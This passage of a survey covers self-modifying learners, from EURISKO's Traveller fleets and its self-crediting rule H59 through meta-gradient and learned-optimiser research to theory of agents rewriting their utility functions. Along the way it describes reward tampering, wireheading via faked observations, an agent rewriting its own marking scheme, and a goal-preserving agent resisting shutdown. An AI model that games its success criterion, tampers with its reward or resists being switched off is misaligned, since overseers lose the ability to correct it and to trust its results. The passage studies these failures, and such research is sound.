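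Lenat typed in 146 units describing the game and a starting fleet of twenty large ships. EURISKO altered the fleet, simulated a battle between two versions and looked for differences that might explain the result. It turned these differences into candidate design rules and tested them against records of earlier battles. If several candidates survived, it designed a new fleet for each, which followed that rule and broke the others, and simulated battles between these fleets. When fleet A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, it kept all the rules involved but lowered their Worth. According to Johnson, the search took about 10,000 simulated battles.

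The game's designers had calculated from a mathematical model that the best fleet would have about twenty huge ships, and most entrants in the 1981 national tournament brought something similar. EURISKO's fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and armed with many small weapons. In a typical battle, 81 of its ships and 15 enemy ships were left after the first exchange of fire. After four exchanges, EURISKO had 46 ships left and the enemy had one. The fleet won the tournament, although nobody connected with the program had played the game before.

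The organisers changed the rules for 1982. Many of the old designs became illegal or useless, but a more general heuristic, to choose a value that was nearly, but not quite, extreme, still helped. The new fleet was mostly fast ships with no armour, and it also won. Lenat told Johnson that the organisers then said they would end the tournaments if he entered and won again, so he withdrew. Most of the detail about these contests comes from Lenat himself.

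He credited the 1981 win 60 per cent to himself and 40 per cent to EURISKO, and thought that neither could have won alone.

### Why battles could check Worth

The result of a simulated battle depended on published tables of costs and damage, and no rule's Worth affected it. H59 could have added its name to a good design rule, but that would not have made a fleet harder to sink. If EURISKO overrated a bad design rule, the fleets built on it tended to lose, and the rating came down.

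The simulator was a less reliable check than this suggests. The units that ran the battles were part of EURISKO's own knowledge base, and Lenat does not say that he protected them. A rule that altered the damage tables could have produced a fleet that was unbeatable in the simulator, and the fault might not have shown until the tournament. EURISKO could not change the organisers' rulebook, which decided the outcome there, but the tournament took place only once a year, after the search was over.

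Some of the winning designs exploited oddities in the rules. For example, a hit on a ship's crew cut the number of crew to the next lower power of ten. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first such hit left 100, which was still enough. Lenat's goal was to win the tournament, which was played under these rules, so exploiting them served his goal directly. It would have been gaming the criterion if the goal had been to learn about naval warfare.

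EURISKO could test a mathematical conjecture on examples, but a true conjecture may still be trivial, and nothing comparable to a lost battle lowered the score of a dull one. This was a problem even though *The Nature of Heuristics*, an earlier report on the project, counts mathematics, programming and games among the most observable fields because a computer can represent them completely. In about 500 hours of work on mathematics, the program considered a thousand new concepts and rated 200 as interesting. People then inspected those 200. They included eleven valuable heuristics, but no powerful one specific to set theory or number theory.

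Lenat suggested that mathematicians had already explored the field too thoroughly, or that he had represented it too rigidly. The lack of an outside measure of worth may also have contributed. One of the useful heuristics did come from something the program could measure, which was time. Multiplying numbers was quick and finding all their factorisations was slow, so EURISKO formed the rule that it is usually worth looking for a fast algorithm before using an inverse function even once.

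### How much of the success was the representation?

AM's concepts were short pieces of Lisp. For example, its definition of a set of sets checked that something was a set and that each of its elements was a set. Replacing "set" with "list" gives lists of lists, which is also a sensible concept. Small blind edits often produced sensible concepts because mathematical ideas are short in Lisp, and Lenat came to think that AM's success looked "much more like a fluke".

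The same edits failed on heuristics, whose conditions or actions could be more than a page of code long. Lenat gradually divided the heuristics among many specialised slots, and as the average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to 3, the edits began to produce good rules again. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown make representation central to their explanation and ask where the meaning of the discovered concepts really resides. If much of it lies in the slots, then the format, much of it Lenat's work, kept EURISKO's changes sensible before the program used Worth to choose among them.

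Outside critics concentrated on AM. Ritchie and Hanna (1984) objected in *AM* that its techniques were obscure despite its impressive performance. Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, partly rebuilt both AM and EURISKO and found that AM's move from sets to numbers had depended on a rule that could work only once. The rule reduced every collection to a row of identical tokens, so collections of the same size looked the same. Lenat then named these rows "Numbers", and Haase argues that the name supplied a meaning the program had not represented.

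Lenat's explanations also changed, from the heuristics to the representation and then to a lack of common knowledge about the world. Dietterich (1987), in *Lenat's AM program*, complained that nobody had tested any of them. He hypothesized that AM's operations produced so many interesting concepts that even a search without heuristics would have found them. He cited Weimin Shen, a student at Carnegie Mellon University, whose brute-force program had rediscovered many of these concepts, including multiplication and logarithms.

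The evidence that EURISKO's heuristics outperformed random search is mixed. Lenat reports that in a simulation of biological evolution, progress was rapid when heuristics guided the mutations and almost absent when mutations were random. For the game Traveller, he argued that random search was unlikely to succeed but did not report a comparison.

### The recovered source code

For decades nobody else could check Lenat's account of EURISKO, because he kept the code to himself and later said he had no copy. In *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* (2023), White_Flame describes finding the code that November by searching for file names printed in Lenat's thesis. The files were in a public archive of Stanford's old computer system, which kept them password-protected until Lenat died. Another programmer, seveno4, has since published a version, *EURISKO*, that runs on a modern revival of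 the Lisp system Lenat used.

The program therefore runs, and people can read the rules that the papers only paraphrase. Neither programmer reports repeating the Traveller results or the rise of H59. The long fleet-design runs were done on Xerox machines, so the Stanford files may not contain the winning version of the knowledge base. Even so, researchers could now run the comparison that Dietterich wanted, for example by giving every rule the same fixed Worth and counting how many good concepts still appear.

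## Meta-learning: keeping only the changes that pay

One of EURISKO's rules earned a top rating by adding its own name to the record of other rules' discoveries. In the 1990s Jürgen Schmidhuber's group at IDSIA, a research institute in Lugano, assigned credit differently. Their programs modified themselves and kept a change only if they collected reward faster after making it. This work belongs to meta-learning, or learning to learn, in which a system uses experience to improve its learning rule as well as its behaviour. Meta-learning often builds on reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to collect more of the numerical rewards its environment gives it.

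### The success-story algorithm

Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering (1997), in *Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement*, describe a learner with a single life and a clock that never restarts. The learner can modify its policy, which determines how it acts and can also determine how it modifies itself. Before each change, it copies the parts it is about to alter onto a stack, from which the last item added is the first removed. At checkpoints, it tests whether the changes recorded on the stack have helped.

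Let R(t) be the total reward up to time t, and let t₁, t₂ and so on be the times at which the surviving changes began. After every checkpoint, the following must hold:

R(t)/t < (R(t) − R(t₁))/(t − t₁) < (R(t) − R(t₂))/(t − t₂) < …

Reward per unit of time must be higher since the first surviving change than over the learner's whole life, and higher still since each later change. If the latest change fails this test, the learner undoes it by restoring the saved parts, then tests the change before it, and continues until a change passes or the stack is empty. The learner keeps or undoes all changes made between the same two checkpoints as a group.

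Suppose a learner changes itself at time 40, when it has collected 16 units of reward, and again at time 70, when it has collected 31.

| Checkpoint | Reward rate over whole life | Rate since the change at 40 | Rate since the change at 70 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time 100, total reward 50 | 50/100 = 0.50 | 34/60 = 0.57 | 19/30 = 0.63 | Both changes stay |
| Time 130, total reward 58 | 58/130 = 0.446 | 42/90 = 0.467 | 27/60 = 0.45 | The learner undoes the change at 70 |
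| Time 130, second test | 0.446 | 0.467 | – | The change at 40 stays |

The second change passed at time 100 but failed at time 130, because the learner had collected only 8 units of reward in between. Comparing reward rates over successive periods gives the same result. The learner averaged 0.40 units of reward per unit of time before the first change, 0.50 between the two changes, and only 0.45 from the second change to time 130, so the second change no longer marked an improvement.

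The algorithm guarantees that, up to the latest checkpoint, reward has come faster since each surviving change than before it. This holds in any environment because it concerns only recorded numbers, although it also holds when the stack of changes is empty. The guarantee does not cover future rewards. The learner assumes that changes that have helped so far will keep helping, and its only evidence about each change is the reward since it was made.

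Passing the test also doesn't prove that a change caused the improvement. A useless change made at time 70 would survive if the task happened to become easier then, and the learner might undo a good change if the task became harder. Schmidhuber and colleagues acknowledge that only an empty stack can pass if reward keeps falling whatever the learner does.

The test also measures the learner's improvement over its own past rather than its success. In one experiment, three agents chased each other, gaining a point for each catch and losing one each time they were caught. All three built up stacks of surviving changes because they lost points more and more slowly.

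### What survived the test

In a maze experiment, a simulated agent had to reach a growing set of goals. It searched for short programs that led to a goal, and after each success it raised the probability of using the successful program's instructions in later searches. This could make the agent too specialised. After it reached the fifth goal, its probabilities favoured that solution so strongly that the sixth was hard to find. As time passed without enough reward, the test undid some of the changes, which made the search for the sixth goal faster.

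With the best learning rate for each version, the agent needed about 873,000 steps for the whole series with the test and 1.82 million without it. It ended with 63 surviving changes to its probabilities with the test and 996 without it.

The maze agent's method of changing its probabilities was fixed. In another experiment, the learner could also change how it changed itself. It drew instructions at random according to adjustable probabilities, and one instruction raised the probability of a chosen instruction by 15 per cent. The learner could also raise the probability of this self-modifying instruction.

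The agent's tasks began with adding two numbers and ended with computing (x + y − z)⁸. After about 100 million attempts, it could compute this hardest function almost perfectly. Random search would have needed about 10¹⁷ attempts to solve it. The agent had made about 500,000 self-modifications, of which about 200 survived. It modified itself much more often soon after the start than near the end, when there was little left to learn.

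The learner could not edit the reward, the clock or the test, but it had some control over when the test took place. A second special instruction ended a series of self-modifications and could set how many more rewards had to arrive before the next checkpoint. Delaying the test can help because a useful change may take a long time to increase rewards, and an early test would remove it. However, the delay also lets the learner protect a bad change for a while. The clock keeps running, so waiting does not improve a poor reward rate, but the learner keeps acting on the bad change until the test. In the function experiment, Schmidhuber and colleagues fixed the wait at five rewards.

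They contrast their approach with Lenat's, which needed a person to define what was interesting. Theirs needs no such person during the run, but someone still has to choose the reward. *Goedel Machines* compares the success-story algorithm, which relies on past reward, with Schmidhuber's later Gödel machine, which requires a proof that a change will help.

### Inner and outer loops

The success-story algorithm can evaluate a change only after the learner has used it. Another approach uses calculus to estimate which way to adjust the learning rule. In its inner loop, an agent learns with an adjustable rule or an internal reward. Its outer loop adjusts that rule or reward to increase a fixed outer objective.

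*Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, van Hasselt and Silver, 2018) applied this to the return, the sum of future rewards that an agent learns to increase. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. An agent that receives one point at every step forever has a return of 10 if γ is 0.9 and 100 if γ is 0.99. A low γ makes the agent short-sighted but often makes early learning easier. Designers usually choose γ by hand, but Xu and colleagues let the outer loop adjust it during training.

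Let θ stand for the agent's weights and η for the adjustable settings, such as γ. The agent uses η to learn from one batch of experience, which changes its weights to θ′. The outer objective J′ then scores the new weights on a later batch. The meta-gradient is

∂J′/∂η = (∂J′/∂θ′) · (dθ′/dη)

The first factor is how much a small change in the new weights would have changed the score, and the second is how much a small change in η would have changed those weights. The outer loop moves η in whichever direction improves the score, and the cycle repeats.

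The outer objective has its own settings, η′, which stay fixed. If it used the adjustable γ, the outer loop could raise the score from 10 to 100 by changing γ from 0.9 to 0.99, with no change in what the agent does. The essay-writing agent did the same thing when it rewrote its marking scheme. Fixing η′ prevents this but doesn't guarantee that η′ is right. Xu and colleagues say that η′ should ideally be a good proxy for the agent's true objective, and that in practice somebody picks a reasonable value.

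In a small test, the method learned to look further ahead from states that led to a reliable reward than from states that led to random noise. On 57 Atari 2600 games, a standard test for reinforcement learning, it set a record at the time.

When the return changes while the agent is learning, the agent's estimates of future reward may still be based on the old return. For example, an agent trained with γ at 0 learns to predict only the next reward, and those predictions are poor as soon as γ rises to 1. Xu and colleagues therefore gave the agent the current settings as an input, so that it could learn suitable estimates for each.

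Another difficulty is deciding how far ahead the outer loop should track a setting's effects. A setting affects all later learning, but tracing every effect takes a lot of computation. Xu and colleagues therefore use an approximation in which older effects fade, and its simplest version counts only the immediate effect. A setting that speeds up learning now but harms it later could then score well. Tracing the effects over a longer run can also make the gradient grow out of control, while cutting the run short biases it. *Understanding and correcting pathologies in the training of learned optimizers* (2018) reports both problems and reduces them by combining two gradient estimates.

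*Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning with an Objective Discovered Online* (2020) replaced the few adjustable settings with a neural network that represented the agent's whole learning objective. The outer loop adjusted this network during a single run, so the objective could change as the agent learned.

### Internal rewards

Around 2010, Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis, Andrew Barto and Jonathan Sorg distinguished between the reward an agent learns from and the goal its designer cares about. In their optimal reward framework, a fitness function scores the agent's whole history. The designer looks for the internal reward that produces the highest expected fitness when the agent learns from it.

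The best internal reward can differ from fitness. Suppose an agent can eat only by opening boxes, and its fitness is the number of meals it eats. The agent may take a long time to learn that opening boxes leads to food, so an internal reward for opening them can help it eat sooner. An agent with unlimited time and computing power would not need that reward, since it could work out the value of opening boxes from the meals alone.

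In 2018, Zeyu Zheng, Junhyuk Oh and Singh used a meta-gradient to learn an internal reward. A second network produced this reward, and the agent learned from the sum of it and the game's own reward. The outer loop adjusted the second network to increase only the game's reward. In later work, Zheng and others trained an internal reward over many agents' lifetimes, so it could guide a new agent's exploration from the start.

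An agent of this kind has two success criteria, an internal reward that can change and a fixed fitness function or game score. The fixed criterion anchors the internal reward only while the outer loop keeps running. If the designers stop the loop and move the agent to a place where the boxes are empty, the agent may keep opening them because nothing corrects its internal reward any longer. Di Paolo's robots had a similar weakness outside the conditions in which they evolved.

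### Discovering a whole learning rule

In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020) learned a complete update rule on toy tasks and found that it could also train agents to play Atari games to some extent. In 2025, Oh, Kemaev and colleagues built a much larger system, DiscoRL.

Each DiscoRL agent produces a policy for choosing actions and extra predictions with no preassigned meaning. A separate meta-network uses the agent's predictions and rewards to determine how the agent should change its outputs. The meta-network starts with random weights, so its first learning rule is random too. A large population of agents shares the meta-network, each learning in its own environment. The outer loop estimates how well the agents perform and uses a meta-gradient to improve the meta-network.

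Oh and colleagues discovered the rule Disco57 on the 57 Atari games and tested it on two other families of games, ProcGen and DMLab-30. They then added those two families to the training set to discover a second rule, Disco103, and tested both rules on three further games. They report that the rules matched or beat the best existing methods on several benchmarks, and that more varied training environments produced stronger rules. Some of the extra predictions came to signal upcoming large rewards.

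*GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026), a small independent version of the experiment, reports the scale of the original. The original agents trained for 20 million to 200 million steps before new ones replaced them. Disco57 reached its best form after about 600 million steps in each game, or 34 billion in total. Discovering Disco103 took 60 hours on 2,048 processor cores.

Once discovery ends, the researchers freeze the meta-network. A new agent that learns with Disco103 can change its behaviour but not the weights of its learning rule. The rule was selected for its results in the training environments and for how agents learned there, so it may work less well in other conditions. Gaspard compared Disco103 with DQN, a standard hand-designed algorithm, on six games, using small agents that received a list of numbers rather than images. Disco103 had the higher average score on two games and DQN on the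 other four.

Gaspard also discovered a new rule on sixteen games generated by random neural networks. The rule did better than its untrained starting point on all 26 games tested, but worse than DQN on all six human-designed ones. Looking only at average scores can also miss failures. In Space Invaders, three of the five agents trained with the new rule scored between 271 and 284, close to DQN's average of 297. The other two scored 19 and 34, well below the untrained rule's average of 150.

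Disco103's weights are frozen, but it has a memory that builds up during an agent's training and affects later updates. Luo (2026), in *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, tested this memory's effect in Catch, a simple game in which a paddle has to catch a falling ball. With the memory working, agents learned the game well at every reward multiplier Luo tested from 0.001 to 1,000. When Luo erased the memory after every update, they learned it well only at multipliers from 1 to 1,000.

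Luo then took memories from agents trained on very large rewards and gave them to new agents that received very small rewards. On a scale where random play scores 0 and perfect play scores 1, the new agents scored 0.53 when the imported memory could keep changing and 0.02 when Luo restored it after every update. Restoring the memory did this harm only when the size of the rewards had changed. Agents whose restored memory came from an agent with the same size of reward scored 0.93.

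Luo also compared how well Disco103 and DQN recovered when the controls were reversed partway through training. When both algorithms replayed past experience from stores of the same size, DQN recovered slightly better, and its lead grew when Luo emptied its store at the moment of the reversal. Disco103 had seemed to recover better when the stores differed in size, but much of that apparent advantage came from the data and not from the learning rule.

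### A network that edits its own weights

DiscoRL still depends on an outer loop that people designed. Some researchers have tried to move more of the learning into the network itself.

In *A Modern Self-Referential Weight Matrix That Learns to Modify Itself*, Irie, Schlag and colleagues (2022) built a network layer whose weights change with every input. The layer is a single matrix, W. Multiplying W by the input gives an output, a key, a query and a learning rate. The key and the query each retrieve a value stored in W. The layer then moves the key's value towards the query's value by a fraction set by the learning rate. Because W produces the key, the query and the learning rate, each change to W can also affect how the layer makes the next one.

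An outer loop still uses ordinary gradient descent to set the matrix's starting values, W₀, so that the edits made during a run lead to good results on the training tasks. Selection therefore happens before the run, and during the run the matrix edits itself with no check on whether each edit helps. *Metalearning Continual Learning Algorithms* (2023) uses the same kind of layer to learn a series of tasks, and training again adjusts only W₀ in that layer.

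Irie and colleagues trained one agent on six ProcGen games and tested it on levels it had not seen. It scored 20.0, compared with 15.3 for the same network without self-modification. The agent reset its matrix to W₀ at the end of each episode (a single play of a game), undoing all its edits, helpful or not. The researchers had been unsure whether self-modification would remain stable over a whole episode, so they also tested a version that reset the matrix at short, fixed intervals. That version scored 16.1, losing most of the benefit.

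The edits were therefore stable enough to be useful within an episode. Irie and colleagues warn that there is "no guarantee" that the edits will preserve the network's training objective in the long run. A learner that never returned to W₀ could drift, with no step to detect it.

### Selection without an optimiser

Kirsch and Schmidhuber (2022), in *Eliminating Meta Optimization Through Self-Referential Meta Learning*, question what self-modification adds when gradient descent sets a network's initial weights. They show that a large enough network with fixed weights and a memory could behave exactly like a self-modifying one by storing the changing weights in its memory. In their view, self-modifying weights become necessary when no outside optimiser sets the values, because any weight the network could not change would then keep an arbitrary value.

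The method starts with a single random network. The network runs for 1,000 steps, changing its own weights, and the program then stores the changed network in an archive. Next, the program picks a network from the archive to run, strongly favouring those with a higher average reward. It doesn't reverse bad changes, but it rarely reruns the networks that contain them. The success-story algorithm instead keeps a single sequence of changes and can undo them, starting with the most recent.

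Given a choice between two options, one always rewarded and one never rewarded, the method found a network that always chose correctly after about 40 rounds. Hill climbing, which adds random noise to the weights and keeps the best result, did equally well. On a harder task, balancing a pole on a moving cart, the self-modifying networks improved faster. This suggests that the process had selected networks that were better at improving themselves as well as at balancing. But the tasks were very small, and the best networks balanced the pole for only about 100 steps.

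The selection step here is the choice of which network gets computing time. Kirsch and Schmidhuber leave open whether this is still a simple outer optimiser. The selection determines which changes persist, using a reward that the networks cannot edit, but it does not specify how a network should change.

### Optimisers that train optimisers

Engineers usually hand-design the optimiser that adjusts a network's weights, and Adam is a common example. A learned optimiser is a neural network that does the same job, so another learned optimiser can train it.

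In *Tasks, stability, architecture, and compute* (2020), Luke Metz and colleagues at Google used Adam to train an optimiser on a large collection of tasks, which took about 5,000 years of processor time. They then used that optimiser to train new ones from scratch. For the first 10,000 updates it did about as well as Adam, although it had never trained an optimiser before. After that, the new optimisers got worse and training diverged.

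The optimiser had learned from training runs of 10,000 steps, and its success criterion covered nothing after that. The paper suggests that longer runs might have prevented the failure. The optimiser also made no progress unless the researchers kept a safeguard from the original set-up, which limited every number in the gradient to between −0.1 and 0.1.

Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Training Learned Optimizers with Randomly Initialized Learned Optimizers*, then trained optimisers without Adam. They started with ten randomly initialised optimisers and used them to train one another. About every three hours, the program compared two of them on 100 tasks. It kept the better one and the optimiser that had been training it, and sometimes assigned the better one a different trainer at random.

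At first the optimisers learned slowly or diverged, because they were random networks training one another. After several days some became useful enough to train the others better, and progress sped up. By the end of the ten-day run on 500,000 processor cores, they did better than Adam even when the researchers had tuned Adam's learning rate separately for each task.

The outer loop's optimiser was now part of the system, but the researchers still supplied the tasks, the scoring and the rule for keeping the better of two optimisers. Selection by score may explain why the population recovered from its early divergence when the 2020 optimiser did not, because it could replace a badly trained optimiser, but the two experiments differed in too many other ways to be sure. The comparison with Adam used the kind of tasks on which the optimisers had trained, so it does not show how well they would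 work on other kinds.

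## An ideal agent that is free to rewrite its utility function

Schmidhuber's learners made a change first and then checked whether reward came faster. An ideal agent could judge a change in advance by predicting its consequences. Since about 2008, researchers have asked whether such an agent would choose to rewrite its own utility function if nothing prevented it. These theoretical agents judge success only by their utility function and take the action with the highest expected utility.

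### Why a rational agent would protect its goals

Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, lists goal preservation among the tendencies he expects in any sufficiently advanced AI system unless its designers counteract them. An agent that aims to win chess games can predict that it will win fewer if its goal changes, so giving up the goal is a bad choice by its present standard. The argument applies even if the agent feels no attachment to its goal.

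Omohundro also expects such systems to make their goals explicit. Self-Aware Systems' *The Basic AI Drives* (2009), the text of a talk on the same subject, gives the example of a chess program that should also play checkers. The program has to decide which game to play at any moment, and a utility function lets it do so by rating both on one scale. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2015) thinks "drives" is the wrong word, because these are just actions that serve whatever utility function the agent has.

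Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, had earlier turned the informal argument into a proof. At each step, his agent chooses an action and also the policy that will choose its next action. The agent could gain by switching to a different policy only if the new policy did better than the old one after some observation. But the old policy always picks the best available combination of action and next policy, and those combinations include whatever the new policy would do. The new policy therefore cannot do better, and the agent keeps the one it has. Schmidhuber reached the same conclusion about his proof-based Gödel machine.

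### Three ways to value the future

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, show that goal preservation depends on how the agent calculates the value of the future. They define three kinds of agent:

- A hedonistic agent scores each future moment with whichever utility function it will have at that moment.
- An ignorant agent scores the future with its present utility function, but predicts its own actions as if its present policy would always stay in charge.
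- A realistic agent also scores the future with its present utility function, but predicts what its modified self would actually do.

In simplified notation, the value Q of an action at time t is:

Hedonistic: Q = E[uₜ₊₁ + γV(π)]

Ignorant: Q = E[uₜ + γVₜ(π)]

Realistic: Q = E[uₜ + γVₜ(πₜ₊₁)]

E is the expected value, u is the utility function, γ is the discount factor and V is the value of everything that follows. The present policy is π, and πₜ₊₁ is the policy the agent will have after the action. The subscript on Vₜ means that the agent scores the whole future with its present utility function.

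Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent that plays chess through a text interface. A bug in the interface lets the agent replace its utility function with one that gives everything the top score. Suppose a win scores 1,000, anything else scores 0, and the agent wins 60 per cent of its games, so a game is worth 600 on average. If the discount factor γ is 0.9 per game, an endless series of games is worth 600/(1 − 0.9) = 6,000.

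Now suppose the agent can install a function that scores everything 1,000 while it plays the current game. From the next game on, it would have no reason to prefer good moves, so assume that it never wins again. (Everitt and colleagues use utilities from 0 to 1, but dividing every figure here by 1,000 would not change any choice.)

| Agent | Value of keeping the present function | Value of installing the new one | Choice |
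|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6,000 | 10,000 | Installs it |
| Ignorant | 6,000 | 6,000 | Either |
| Realistic | 6,000 | 600 | Keeps the present one |

The hedonistic agent counts 1,000 for every game, won or lost. The ignorant agent predicts that it will keep winning 60 per cent of its games either way, so it may install the new function by accident. The realistic agent expects that installing the function would earn it 600 from the current game and nothing afterwards. This prediction is correct, since any agent that installs the function earns 600 by the designers' standard.

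*Self-Modification and Mortality in Artificial Agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2011) presents a similar choice, called the Simpleton Gambit. A famous scientist you trust completely offers you an operation that will make you happy forever but leave you as intelligent as a stone.

An agent that has installed the new function has no reason to restore the old one, because it scores 1,000 either way. Everitt and colleagues warn that in the worst case the agent would care only about surviving to keep receiving its score, and could be hard to stop. In milder cases it would be indifferent to being switched off.

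### The theorem and its assumptions

Everitt and colleagues prove that a realistic agent whose first policy is optimal makes only harmless changes to itself. Every action it later takes is as good, by the original utility function, as the action the first policy would have taken. The agent may still modify itself, for example to compute faster. Hibbard had shown only that some optimal agent never modifies itself, whereas this theorem covers every optimal realistic agent, however it breaks ties. The theorem applies only to situations the agent actually reaches, so a later policy could contain terrible instructions for a situation that never arises.

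The agent in this model can make any modification at any step, so its utility function is not fixed in the way the homeostat's relay threshold is. The function stays the same only because the agent uses it to judge possible changes and finds no reason to replace it. If the agent's judgement fails, nothing else prevents it from replacing the function.

The theorem assumes that the agent knows which of its actions will modify it. Everitt and colleagues mention a Mars rover that runs into a rock and damages its computer, which changes its future policy just as new code would. A rover that does not foresee the damage is in the same position as the ignorant agent, whatever its designers intended. Everitt and colleagues call relaxing this assumption an important next step.

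They also assume "modification independence": self-modification does not in itself raise or lower utility, and the environment does not react to it. Hibbard similarly assumes that the environment cannot read or write the agent's program. Both assumptions fail if other people can inspect the agent. Suppose a blackmailer can see that the agent would rather pay than suffer a threatened loss. If the agent rewrites its utility function so that paying is always the worst outcome, and can show that it has done so, the threat becomes pointless. The rewrite may then be a good choice according to the original utility function.

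Hibbard's proof requires a constant discount factor too. Without one, as the online forum thread *Value learners & wireheading* shows, an agent that plans a fixed number of steps ahead has a reason to shorten its successor's horizon by one step at a time. For example, a hedonist who only ever cares about the next three years might take out a loan that falls due just after that. Two years later, the repayment will be only a year away, and worrying about it will spoil the fun. The hedonist's best plan today therefore includes making sure that the later self doesn't look so far ahead.

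The agent can still learn. In this model, a policy specifies an action for every possible history, so an agent that acts differently after new experience may still be following the same policy. Hibbard adds that an agent improves its model of the world by looking back at what has happened, and cannot use its present model to find out in advance that another would predict better.

### How small errors can grow

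No real agent always finds the best action, so *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) examines what happens to the theorem when the agent is slightly imperfect. It considers four imperfections: choosing actions that are not quite the best, having a slightly wrong utility function, holding slightly wrong beliefs about the world, and discounting the future too heavily.

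For each imperfection, they calculated the most an agent could lose from step t onward. The agent receives between 0 and 1 unit of utility per step, so the most it can gain is 1/(1 − γ). The table below applies their formulas with γ = 0.9 and an error, ε, of 0.01. In the last row, the correct discount factor, γ*, is 0.99, and k = −1/log₂γ. The percentages are shares of the most the agent could still gain.

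| Imperfection | Largest loss | Step 1 | Step 40 | Step 67 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices up to ε below the best | ε/γᵗ⁻¹, but at most 1/(1 − γ) | 0.1% | 6% | 100% |
| Utility function wrong by up to ε | 2ε/(1 − γ) | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Beliefs wrong by up to ε | 2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)) | 17% | 17% | 17% |
| Discounting too heavily | About (2γ*ᵏ − 1)/(1 − γ*) | 87% | 87% | 87% |

The loss in the first row grows exponentially because of discounting. A loss at step 67 counts for only 0.9⁶⁶, or about a thousandth, of its size when the agent evaluates it at step 1. Suppose the agent adopts a chain of policies, each installing the next. The first 66 act perfectly, and all the later ones do nothing useful. From step 67 on, the agent loses all 10 units it could have gained. Seen from step 1, that is a loss of 0.0096, within the tolerance of 0.01.

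An agent that cannot modify itself and stays within 0.01 of the best in every situation must still act well at step 67. A self-modifying agent can meet that tolerance at the start and then pass control to successors that do not. In the essay example, comparing each version with the first revealed the gradual decline. Here, the first version approves the whole chain because the damage is so far in the future. To catch the damage, someone would have to evaluate the agent again at step 67 without discounting the result back to step 1.

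The other three imperfections don't grow, because the agent still makes the best choice according to its own utility function, beliefs and discount factor. It has no reason to adopt a successor that would do worse by those standards, so its error stays the same at every step. Tětek and colleagues show that such an agent can lose no more with self-modification than without it. A constant loss can still be large. An agent with a discount factor of 0.9 may give up all later good steps for about six good steps now, a very bad trade when judged with a discount factor of 0.99.

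These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues do not claim that every imperfect agent would deteriorate like this. The growing loss matters little to someone who really discounts the future at the rate γ, but it does matter if the designers chose γ only to make the calculations manageable. The bound is also an average, so an agent can stay within it and still lose everything in some rare situation. Tětek and colleagues also found that, even for an agent that makes no errors, the original theorem holds only with probability one, whereas Everitt and colleagues had stated that it holds without exception.

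Pu and colleagues consider it an open question how well requirements like these hold when the agent's improvement mechanism is a language model that is repeatedly revised.

### Why a reward signal does not make an agent realistic

In reinforcement learning, the agent receives its reward as part of what it observes. If a realistic agent's utility function is "the latest reward", then by the theorem it has no reason to rewrite that function. But Everitt and colleagues point out that the agent could alter the chess program so that it reports a win after every game. The utility function would stay the same but would no longer depend on how well the agent played chess. The light-seeking machine had the same weakness when Ashby put a filter over its sensor.

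Many systems now learn a model of what people want and use its output as the reward. This model is a file on a computer, and an agent may be able to change it. A hedonistic agent tries to get the highest scores the model will produce in future, even if the model has been altered. A realistic agent predicts what would happen after the alteration but scores those events with the present model. *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarises later work by Everitt, Hutter, Kumar and Krakovna, which found that this second way of scoring removes the incentive to tamper with the reward process. Designers have to build in this way of scoring, because learning an accurate reward model does not supply it.

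Scoring with the present model does not solve the problem of false observations. Ring and Orseau imagined a "delusion box" that lets an agent replace what it observes with anything it likes. They argued that agents seeking rewards, goals or correct predictions would all use it. To address this, Hibbard proposed calculating utility from the agent's learned model of the world, so that a false observation has no value in itself.

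In one of Hibbard's examples, a variable in the environment takes a new random value every four steps, and the agent scores a point when its previous action matches the variable. By watching, the agent can match it on three steps out of four and guess on the other, for an average score of 0.875. If it covers its sensor with a pleasing picture, it has to guess every time and averages 0.5. The agent therefore keeps watching. Hibbard demonstrates this in two small examples and does not prove it for agents in general. He notes that in a fully predictable world, an agent that had learned the rules would gain nothing from further observation.

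### Dewey's agent: learning which utility function is right

In some cases the designers want the criterion to move, because they do not yet know what it should be. Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, gives the agent a pool of possible utility functions and a rule for judging how likely each one is to be right, given everything that has happened. The agent chooses the action that maximises

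Σ P₁(h) Σ U(h) P₂(U | h)

The first sum runs over possible histories h, and P₁(h) is the probability of h if the agent takes the action. The second sum runs over the utility functions U in the pool, and P₂(U | h) is the probability that U is the right one given h.

*Value learners & wireheading* illustrates this with a drone that has to deliver a sandwich to you, either at home or at work. The drone does not know where you are, but can find out. Suppose a correct delivery is worth 10, a wrong one is worth 0, and finding out lowers the total by 1. The drone can expect 5 if it guesses, but gets 9 if it finds out first.

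A drone that used only its present mixture of the two utility functions would not check your location, because either destination is worth 5 by that mixture and learning your location first would reduce that to 4. Everitt and colleagues describe a general form of this problem, in which a realistic agent whose utility function changes as it learns will want to turn itself into one that does not learn. Dewey's agent avoids this because it scores each possible future by weighting the utility functions with the probabilities that the evidence in that future would justify.

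Dewey's agent avoids the hedonistic agent's mistake because it cannot choose the rule that connects evidence to utility functions, although both agents let the future affect the scoring. The forum post points out that the inner sum in the formula depends only on the history, so the whole pool amounts to one fixed utility function over histories. The agent changes only its opinion about which member of the pool is right. Dewey argues that such an agent would not rewrite the overall function, for the usual goal-preservation reason. Nor would it gain by tampering with its sensors, because its record would contain evidence of the tampering, and a well-designed function would discount the false readings.

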